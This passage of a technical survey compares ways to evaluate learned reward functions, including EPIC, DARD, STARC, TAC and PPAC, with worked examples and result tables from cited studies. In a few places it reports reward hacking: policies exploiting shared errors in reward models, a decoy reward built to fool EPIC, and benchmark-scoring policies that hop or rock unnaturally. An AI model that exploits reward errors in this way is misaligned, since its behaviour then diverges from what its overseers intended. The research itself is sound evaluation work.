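Data from several people in the same environment help in a different way, because one person's data can fill gaps in another's if their behaviour has enough in common. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway closing a line, after which commuters with different priorities will switch to stations that many of them have never used. Its method assumes that everyone's behaviour is a mixture of a few shared patterns. Pooling data this way doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, so the method also assumes that the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy is known.

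Researchers scored learned rewards by their correlation with the true ones, separately for states the person had visited and states only other people had visited. In a simulated recommender system with 128 users and 500 decisions from each, their method had a correlation of 0.78 in states the person had not visited, compared with 0.18 for a similar method that treats users separately. On a simulated highway, the corresponding correlations were closer, at 0.88 and 0.74.

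They then changed the recommender so that it offered less of each user's favourite genre. Copying the old behaviour worked well before the change but got worse as the change grew. For every extra 10% of time that users spent in states they had not visited before, the separate method's return fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the shared method's return didn't change significantly. Tran, Wan and colleagues ran this test only in the recommender, because plausible changes to their other two environments did not push agents into unfamiliar states. A transfer test can be too easy if doing well in the new environment never depends on the parts of the reward that are in doubt.

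In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied how errors from the old environment carry over to the new one. They learned from 2,500 simulated treatments of sepsis and planned for a version of the simulator with different disease dynamics. The obvious two-stage method estimates the reward first and then plans with it. Their joint method solves both problems together, so that a poor fit in the old simulator causes smaller errors in the new one. A variant starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction.

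| Method | Regret | Squared error in state values | Squared error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Joint | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Joint, with correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

The joint method cut the value error by more than 90% but the regret by less than 2%. The variant had by far the worst reward error, yet its regret was as low as the joint method's. Hao and colleagues attribute the variant's reward error to the "no treatment" option, which they use as the baseline for every other reward. They also fix that option's reward in advance to select one of the many rewards that fit. This choice does not affect behaviour in the old simulator but can change the best policy in the new one, so the experiment measures estimation error but does not test the choice of reward.

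### Tests without a true reward

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the true reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues say that validation on real behavioural data "remains open". An evaluator who doesn't know the true reward can still collect demonstrations in the new environment and score them with the previously learned reward.

Suppose the walker's field dries until 3 m of mud are left, and she takes M seven times, N twice and S once, close to the shares her true costs predict. The table compares these new walks with the original ten and includes the recipe that fits the original walks perfectly.

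| | NLL, original field | NLL, drier field | Walks on planned route, original field | Walks on planned route, drier field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.81 | 0.81 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Candidate A | 1.91 | 3.92 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Candidate B | 1.51 | 0.96 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Candidate C | 1.35 | 0.97 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Log-probability recipe | 0.80 | 1.84 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

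The recipe had the best NLL in the original field, but in the new environment its NLL is worse than the 1.10 that guessing would score. The evaluator can see this without knowing the true costs, using only ten more walks and a map of the remaining mud. However, if the walker kept using the bridge out of habit, the recipe would still look right.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory uses another quantity that can be calculated without the true reward, the amount by which the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the learned reward. In the drier field, the new walks cost on average 3.6 more than the cheapest route according to A, but only 0.4 more according to the true costs. This simple version gives a perfect score to a cost of zero everywhere, which theirs avoids by also giving credit for varied behaviour. But the reversed reward in their two-state example still passes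 the test in both training environments, so the check is useful only where the expert's choices have consequences.

Task success is easier to measure because it doesn't require an expert in the new environment. Anyone can see whether an agent has got round the wall in the maze. But somebody has to decide what counts as success, and a success rate still doesn't distinguish between the walker's three candidates.

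Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several test tasks and perhaps choosing them to be as hard as possible for the learned reward. For the walker, two fields are enough. Scoring each candidate by its lower match rate in the two fields gives A and C two walks out of ten, B one, and the true cost function seven.

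## Distances between reward functions

Weight alignment compares two rewards without planning, but both must be weighted sums of the same features, which rules out rewards computed by neural networks. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance computed only from the two functions' values on the same moves. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) because it is 0 between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

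A distance between reward functions is meant as an alternative to training a new policy on each learned reward. Training is slow, and as the drying field showed, a reward that does perfectly in one environment can do badly in another.

### Removing shaping and correlating the rest

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. This step is called canonicalisation:

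C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from distributions the evaluator chooses. The formula adds the discounted average reward for moves out of s′, subtracts the average reward for moves out of s, and subtracts a constant.

Let μ be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and it adds γ[γμ − Φ(s′)], −[γμ − Φ(s)] and −γ[γμ − μ] to the three averages. These terms sum to zero, so shaping disappears.

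The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves, the coverage distribution. The distance is then

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 when they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

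Suppose an agent in one of two rooms, X and Y, can stay or move to the other at each step, and the discount factor is 0.5. The original reward gives 4 for moving from X to Y and 0 otherwise. The shaped copy uses a potential of 0 in X and −8 in Y. A third reward, which is not equivalent to the first two, gives 4 for every step that ends in Y.

| Move | Original | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both | Third reward | Its canonical form |
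|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −2 |
| X to Y | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Y to X | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Y to Y | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Under the original reward, the average reward is 2 for moves out of X, 0 for moves out of Y, and 1 for all moves, so the canonical reward for going from X to Y is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. For the shaped copy, the corresponding averages are 0, 6 and 3, and the canonical reward for the same move is also 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 0 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

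The best policy under the original reward and its shaped copy is to keep moving between the rooms, whereas under the third reward it is to stay in Y. Without canonicalisation, the Pearson distance from the original is 0.87 for the shaped copy and 0.46 for the third reward, so the third reward wrongly appears closer. The EPIC distances are 0 for the shaped copy and 0.53 for the third reward.

### The walker's candidates

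If a cost depends only on the ground the walker steps onto, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the original costs. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to test predicted rewards. For the walker, counting each metre of the three routes once gives 26 dry metres, 6 muddy metres and one metre on the bridge.

Candidates A and B then have a distance of 0 from the true cost, although the best route under B goes through the mud. All three functions are 1 plus some multiple of the mud, and correlation doesn't depend on the constant or the multiple. Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC for discounted tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every step is harmless. The walker's task ends, so an added constant can change which route is best.

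The usual remedy is to treat the goal as a place where she stays forever at no cost. The second column of distances is for the case where half the steps compared are at the goal. The last column uses a simpler measure, episode return correlation (ERC), which is the Pearson distance between the total costs of whole paths. The three routes have equal weight here.

| Candidate | Value lost | EPIC, walking steps only | EPIC, half the steps at the goal | ERC |
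|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

With the goal included, EPIC ranks the candidates B, C, A, the reverse of the ranking by expected value difference (EVD). B's costs are nearly right for every patch of ground, but the remaining error is just large enough to change her route, which EPIC does not take into account. ERC gives the same ranking as EVD here, but it also depends on the coverage. If the evaluator weights the routes by the ten held-out walks, its distances become 0.27 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.85 for C, so B and C swap places.

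### Comparison with retrained policies

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with ERC and with NPEC, which searches for the scaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other. For two equivalent rewards in a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. ERC failed because episodes started in different places, so shaping changed their total rewards by different amounts. NPEC failed because its search was inaccurate. Comparing all the rewards in the task took 31 hours with NPEC and less than two hours with EPIC, or 17 seconds with EPIC at lower precision.

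They then learned rewards in a maze from artificial data and trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward for two coverage distributions, one from random actions and one that also includes an expert's actions. Returns are averages over nine training runs.

| Reward | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, random and expert | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
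|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. It is less informative about finer differences. The reward learned from preferences is twice as far from the true reward as the one learned from reward values, yet it gave a higher return after the wall moved. It even gave a higher return than the true reward did, so some of these differences in return must come from training.

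In the original maze, the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Only new policies, which explored other parts of the maze, showed how bad those rewards were.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table to make their own method, EPIC, fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely reach that spot and the expert's path does not pass near it, so the EPIC distance from the true reward was small: 0.02 with random actions alone and 0.00005 with expert actions alone. A policy trained on this reward goes to that spot instead of the goal. EPIC detected the problem only when the coverage distribution combined both kinds of behaviour.

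They also prove an upper bound on EVD:

EVD ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K is how many times more often the two best policies may make a particular move, at a particular moment, than that distribution includes it. The bound applies whatever the transition function is, as long as K is large enough.

The bound can be very loose in practice. A grid with 100 cells and four actions has 40,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With uniform coverage of these, a fixed start and deterministic moves, K is 40,000. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is +1 or −1, the bound is 6.4 million times D, but no policy's return can be more than 20 below the best policy's. The bound is therefore useful only if D is below about three in a million.

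### Moves that cannot happen

In that grid, at most 400 of the 40,000 combinations are possible, because each action in each cell leads to one next cell. EPIC's canonicalisation also averages over the impossible ones. This is intentional, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward's values for impossible moves are arbitrary, because the training data contain no examples of them, such as a home robot teleporting across a room.

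Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) uses a transition model to avoid most such moves. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as before. The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but the two states are at least close together.

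Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The figures below are averages of five runs, with coverage from random actions.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy, with noise for impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
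| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The reward learned from preferences is slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than the one learned from reward values, but the policy trained on the preference-based reward did far worse. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, though their distances differ by only 0.014 while the policies' returns differ by 50. In a second task, steering between bouncing balls, a well-fitted learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward, but a DARD distance of only 0.03.

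DARD's advantage depends on the environment staying much the same after the test. It also needs a good transition model, since an inaccurate one can make different rewards look equivalent. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps. The differences that remain after canonicalisation are so small that noise in the learned reward can dominate them. This is why DARD did badly in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used.

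Both distances become unreliable when the evaluator has only a limited sample of recorded moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show this in an example with eight states, where the rewards were all shaped versions of the same constant and should have been zero after canonicalisation. With every move in the sample, EPIC's canonicalised rewards were exactly zero. The standard deviation of the result for one move was 2.8 when a third of the moves were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing.

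The SRRD distance adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that the potentials cancel and most of the required moves are likely to be in the sample. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could only step to adjacent cells, SRRD recognised shaped copies much better than the older distances did, while EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards.

### STARC and bounds in both directions

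*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. Each metric first applies a canonicalisation function to both reward functions, which removes every difference that cannot affect how policies rank in a given environment. It then divides each result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards with an ordinary distance, such as the straight-line one.

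The canonicalisation has to remove more than potential shaping. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. Every policy's value stays the same, but EPIC and DARD can treat the two rewards as different. One canonicalisation that removes both kinds of difference is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

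where S′ is drawn from the environment's transition function and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This measures how much better or worse action a is than following the fixed policy from s. In the two-room example with random actions, V is 3 in X and 1 in Y, and the formula gives the same canonical numbers as EPIC. The two methods differ when some moves are impossible or outcomes are uncertain.

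Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric d is sound and complete. A metric is sound if, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

V(π₁; R) − V(π₂; R) ≤ U × (best value − worst value) × d(R, R̂)

for some constant U. Both the values and the range on the right are measured under the true reward R. A small distance therefore guarantees that switching policies on the advice of the learned reward can't cost much. A metric is complete if, for some positive constant L, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same range times d. A large distance then guarantees that some such switch would be costly. Any two metrics with both properties agree up to constant factors.

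Soundness covers switches between any two policies, not just switches to the best one, so a reward can have an EVD of 0 and still be a nonzero distance from the true one. If we treat the walker's choice of route as a single decision, the STARC distances based on the formula above and straight-line distance are 0.46 for A, 1.73 for B and 1.41 for C. These are exactly twice the ERC distances in the earlier table.

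A's distance is not 0 because A gives the wrong costs to some mixtures of routes. It gives a cost of 13 to always taking S, and the same cost to taking M on one walk in fourteen and N on the rest. The true costs are 13 and 12.14, so a walker who trusted A might always take S and lose 0.86, out of a possible range of 2.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its upper bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies have almost the same value. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss matters relative to the range of values a policy could achieve. In the 100-cell grid, suppose two random rewards agree on all the impossible moves but are exact opposites on the possible ones. They rank policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance over all combinations is only about 0.1. The evaluator can instead compute the correlation over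 just the possible moves, as Gleave and colleagues did in the maze, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's proven properties fail if the two steps use different distributions.

DARD has no proven upper bound and isn't complete. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. Two reward functions in this environment are zero for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are therefore equally good under both, but DARD assigns the two reward functions a positive distance.

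Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by working with one specified environment. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the distance when the environment changes, and a low value in the old environment guarantees nothing in the new one.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards, generated in random environments with 32 states and four actions, which were small enough for exact calculation. They calculated how strongly each distance correlated with the value lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC metric. A version of the STARC metric that adds up absolute differences reached 0.873.

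The robot arm was a harder test because Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the real distance is 0. A reward with a second, lesser target scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. The order is right, but an evaluator who saw only a score of 0.90 could not tell whether the reward was perfect or badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues think the error arises because noise always adds to the distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating a value function can take about as much work as finding a policy, which is the work that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid.

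### Stand-ins for the true reward

All these experiments used a known true reward, as do most studies that report such distances. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, used EPIC to show that additional training brought rewards from vision-language models closer to the true ones in several simulated tasks.

Where no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing candidates with a trusted stand-in, such as a reward learned from a much larger set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in P is within ε of the true reward R, then

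D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, P) + ε

ERC also obeys the triangle inequality. For the walker, the ERC distance between C and A is 0.53, and A is 0.23 from the true cost. An evaluator who used A as the stand-in and knew the 0.23 could conclude that C is at most 0.76 from the true cost (the actual distance is 0.71). Gleave and colleagues consider a true reward that takes substantial resources to evaluate, which the evaluator can consult a limited number of times to estimate the stand-in's distance from it. If nobody can consult the true reward, the evaluator can only guess that distance.

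Even a benchmark's reward can be a poor stand-in for the true one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code after seeing the results. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies achieved more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies got similar scores by hopping backwards and by rocking on the spot. A learned reward very close to this benchmark reward would have the same flaw.

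The paper also measured EPIC distances between the generated rewards and the benchmarks' rewards for four systems. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. These distances barely predicted which rewards led to good policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks, whereas a useful distance would have a clearly negative correlation. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. These results are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee good behaviour only when the distance is close to 0. At 0.2 or 0.3, how easily a policy can learn from a reward may matter more than how similar that reward is to the benchmark's.

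A distance can also be large because the reference leaves out something the demonstrator cared about. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned separate rewards for different ways of bending a robot arm towards a target. Each was far from the true reward, which depends only on where the fingertip is. Taking the highest of these rewards for each move reduced the distance. Whether the separate rewards are worse depends on whether the user cares how the arm reaches the target.

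### Agreement between training runs

An evaluator can also calculate distances between learned rewards, without a reference reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents and tested whether a reward's nearest neighbours came from the same agent. For adversarial IRL rewards in a robot manipulation data set, the nearest neighbours identified the correct agent 91.8% of the time using SRRD, 87.1% using EPIC and 85.9% using uncanonicalised rewards. For hospital records, the figures were 63.3%, 60.7% and 56.5% respectively. The rewards therefore contain information about which agent produced the behaviour, but they could be just as distinctive if they were consistently wrong.

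Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions from different methods or data sets, and argue that a larger group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This evidence is weaker if the methods could have made the same mistake. In the earlier example of three equally good roads, every run that assumes the wrong behaviour model will learn the same false cost.

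Disagreement between two candidate rewards is more informative than agreement. By the triangle inequality, if two rewards are a distance d apart, at least one of them is d/2 or more from the true reward. The walker's candidates A and B have an ERC distance of 0.96, so an evaluator could tell without knowing the true costs that at least one of them is 0.48 or more away from them. Agreement does not limit how far the candidates are from the true reward, because two identical rewards can both be at the maximum distance from it.

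Canonicalisation prevents runs from seeming to disagree when they differ only by shaping. The runs also need to be compared on transitions that a new policy might reach, including ones outside the training data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that reward networks can give falsely high rewards to situations absent from the training data, and that newly trained policies sometimes learn to reach those situations. In one environment, using an ensemble of five networks instead of one eliminated these failures, since the ensemble's false rewards tended to be lower. Comparing the five networks only on the training data would have missed most of their disagreement.

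*Helping or Herding?* (2023) measured agreement between reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. The models disagreed on unfamiliar data, but those fine-tuned from the same pretrained network agreed substantially more than those fine-tuned from different ones, so their agreement was partly due to shared pretraining. Ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because a policy can still exploit an error that all the models share.

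## Ranking trajectories and policies in place of a known reward

Measuring how far a learned reward function is from the true one requires the true reward, or at least a trusted substitute. Few people can write such a function, but many can watch two recorded trajectories (paths, with the actions taken along them) and say which is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses these judgments as the reference instead.

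### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the evaluator works out which trajectory in each pair has the higher total under the candidate reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two sets of comparisons agree. It is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order under the reward and in the person's judgment, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is between −1 and 1. The person doesn't have to compare every possible pair.

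In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car gets a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is a gamble that ends in safe driving 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

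The walker prefers N to S and S to M. The table gives each candidate's TAC for three sets of comparisons. The gamble in the last column is to take M on one walk in ten and N on the others.

| | N, S and M | Ten held-out walks | N, S, M and the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Candidate B | −0.33 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Candidate C | 0 | −0.63 | −0.24 |

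With one walk per route, the candidates rank in the same order as by expected value difference (EVD). With the ten held-out walks, B and C swap places. Pairs of walks along the same route are tied on both sides and drop out, and 14 of the remaining 23 pairs compare N with S, which B ranks correctly and C ranks incorrectly. A's exaggerated cost of mud affects only the last column. The gamble's average true cost is 12.2, less than that of S, but A puts it at 13.4. Comparing gambles is much harder than comparing two videos, so in practice A would probably keep its perfect score.

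Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change TAC. Neither does potential shaping, provided that both members of each pair have the same distribution of start states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if those distributions differ, some potential function will reverse the order. They also prove that adding a constant to every step leaves TAC unchanged, but only for tasks that never end. Adding 1 to the cost of every metre lowers the TAC of the walker's true cost function from 1 to −0.33.

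A person can rank only a limited number of trajectories. To see how many are enough, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent must avoid hunger but can't eat while it is thirsty. They took trajectories from partly trained agents of low, medium and high skill so that the behaviour varied. Scores based on 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. Twelve trajectories are enough to find the bad rewards in this small game, but the resulting scores may put two similar rewards in the wrong order.

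### Two studies with practitioners

Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience then chose between reward functions for the same game, with and without the score. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and picked the better of two functions, four times under each of three conditions. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trains better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's TAC, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the functions alone to 1.96 with the TAC and 1.83 with both the TAC and the plot.

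Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by how many steps the agent spent without hunger, rather than using a human expert's rankings, and they judged the trained agents by the same measure. The TAC scores therefore came from the true objective, which an evaluator normally lacks. The choices were also easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs of functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one.

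A second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulator where a craft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to fit these preferences. All could see the total reward of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC after every change.

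Agents trained on the final rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of test runs for the TAC group and 20% for the other five participants (p = 0.042, one-sided). The standard error in this smaller group was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more participant with a working reward would have doubled the group's average, so the study is encouraging but far from conclusive. Tuning was still slow with TAC. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

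This is why Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a training objective. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function of the difference in total reward, so a neural network can learn from it. They prove that, as this function approaches a sharp step, the best rewards are exactly those that put every training pair in the right order. All these rewards tie, so a perfect TAC can't distinguish between them. In the walker's field, for example, any cost above 0.83 per muddy metre gives a TAC of 1 on the three routes if the other costs are correct. TAC is also no longer a fair test of a reward when it is computed on the comparisons used to train that reward.

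### Building a ranked chain of policies

People often supply only good and bad examples. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) automatically generate a series of intermediate policies, each of which should be better than the last. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) measures whether the candidate reward ranks them in that order.

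Each data point is a pair of trajectories from the same start state, one preferred and one rejected. Wang and colleagues assume that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, which is optimal for the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a second policy.

The first step is to estimate the expert's action values. Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. An existing algorithm, SPOIL, repeatedly looks for the Q that gives the expert's actions the greatest advantage over the current policy's, then changes that policy to favour actions with a high Q.

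Next, a network learns to copy the rejected trajectories, which gives the first policy in the chain, π₁. Each later policy follows from the one before it:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp[Q(s, a)/α]

The update makes actions with high expert values more likely, and a smaller α makes each change larger. Wang and colleagues repeat the update until the policy matches the expert's, then select K policies whose estimated values are roughly evenly spaced.

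Finally, the evaluator runs all K policies from each start state in the data, averages their total reward under the candidate function and ranks them. Spearman's correlation compares this ranking with the order of the chain. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [K(K² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. PPAC is the average of ρ over the start states. The same chain can serve for any number of candidate rewards, so nobody has to train a new policy for each. But the policies do have to run somewhere, which requires a simulator or a lot of robot time.

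### Tests on DoorKey and HalfCheetah

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC in two simulated tasks. In DoorKey, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it earns more for arriving sooner. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot must run forward without wasting effort. The preferred trajectories came from a fully trained agent and the rejected ones from a half-trained version. Each agent supplied 5 trajectories in DoorKey, where K = 5, and 50 in HalfCheetah, where K = 20. The DoorKey scores are averages over ten random layouts.

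They built five rewards for each task: the true reward, a shaped copy, two versions with a small or large bonus for an irrelevant second goal, and one meant to carry no information. They also tried making the chain in two other ways, by adding increasing noise to a copy of the preferred behaviour and by saving policies at several points during adversarial imitation training. Here are the scores for DoorKey.

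| Reward | STARC distance (lower is better) | TAC | PPAC, noise chain | PPAC, adversarial chain | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Shaped copy | 1.32 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Small second goal | 1.66 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Large second goal | 1.73 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Constant | 1.60 | −1 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

The scores for HalfCheetah follow.

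| Reward | STARC distance (lower is better) | TAC | PPAC, noise chain | PPAC, adversarial chain | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 0.67 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small second goal | 0.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large second goal | 0.81 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only score that treats the true reward and its shaped copy alike and clearly separates the other three in both tasks. Its scores for the true reward are nearly perfect. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.98 is equivalent to one such swap in every five rankings.

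TAC gives a perfect score to every reward but the last. This result reflects the data more than the coefficient, since every comparison was between an expert and a half-trained agent. In Hungry-Thirsty, the trajectories ranged from very bad to very good, so TAC compared many more levels of performance. TAC would also distinguish between rewards in much the same way if it were calculated on the PPAC chain.

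The reward with the small second goal also may not deserve a much lower score than the true one. Wang and colleagues assumed the order of quality when they built the five rewards. If the small bonus doesn't change the best policy, this reward has an EVD of 0, like the walker's candidate A.

The scores in the bottom rows are odd, because a reward with no information should score about 0. The likely reason in DoorKey is that runs end at the goal, so better policies finish sooner and collect a positive constant fewer times, which ranks the chain in reverse order. A negative constant would rank it correctly and score about +0.94, despite containing no information about keys or doors. The paper's claim that adding a constant to the reward leaves PPAC unchanged is therefore true only if all runs have the same length.

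HalfCheetah runs do have a fixed length, so the random reward's −0.93 must have another cause. Negating a reward reverses its ranking of the policies, so the negative of this random reward would have scored +0.93. A useless reward can evidently get a very good or very bad PPAC by luck.

### STARC and the shaped copy

The STARC distance between a reward and its shaped copy is 0 by definition, but Wang and colleagues report 1.32 and 0.67. They conclude that STARC fails to detect that the two are equivalent. An exact calculation would have given 0, so the error must come from the estimation, as in the robot-arm test by Skalse and colleagues. The true reward's distance of 0 from itself doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the errors cancel when a function is compared with itself on the same samples.

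Wang and colleagues also wrongly call STARC unbounded. STARC first scales both rewards to size 1, so the distance between them can't exceed 2 if size and distance are measured in the same way. All the STARC distances they report are below 2.

Their criticism still matters in practice, because an evaluator who can't calculate STARC exactly has to rely on an estimate that can rank rewards in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues defended their noisy estimates by saying that they ranked the rewards correctly, but in HalfCheetah the estimates wrongly placed the shaped copy farther from the true reward than the version with a small second goal.

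### Can the chain be trusted?

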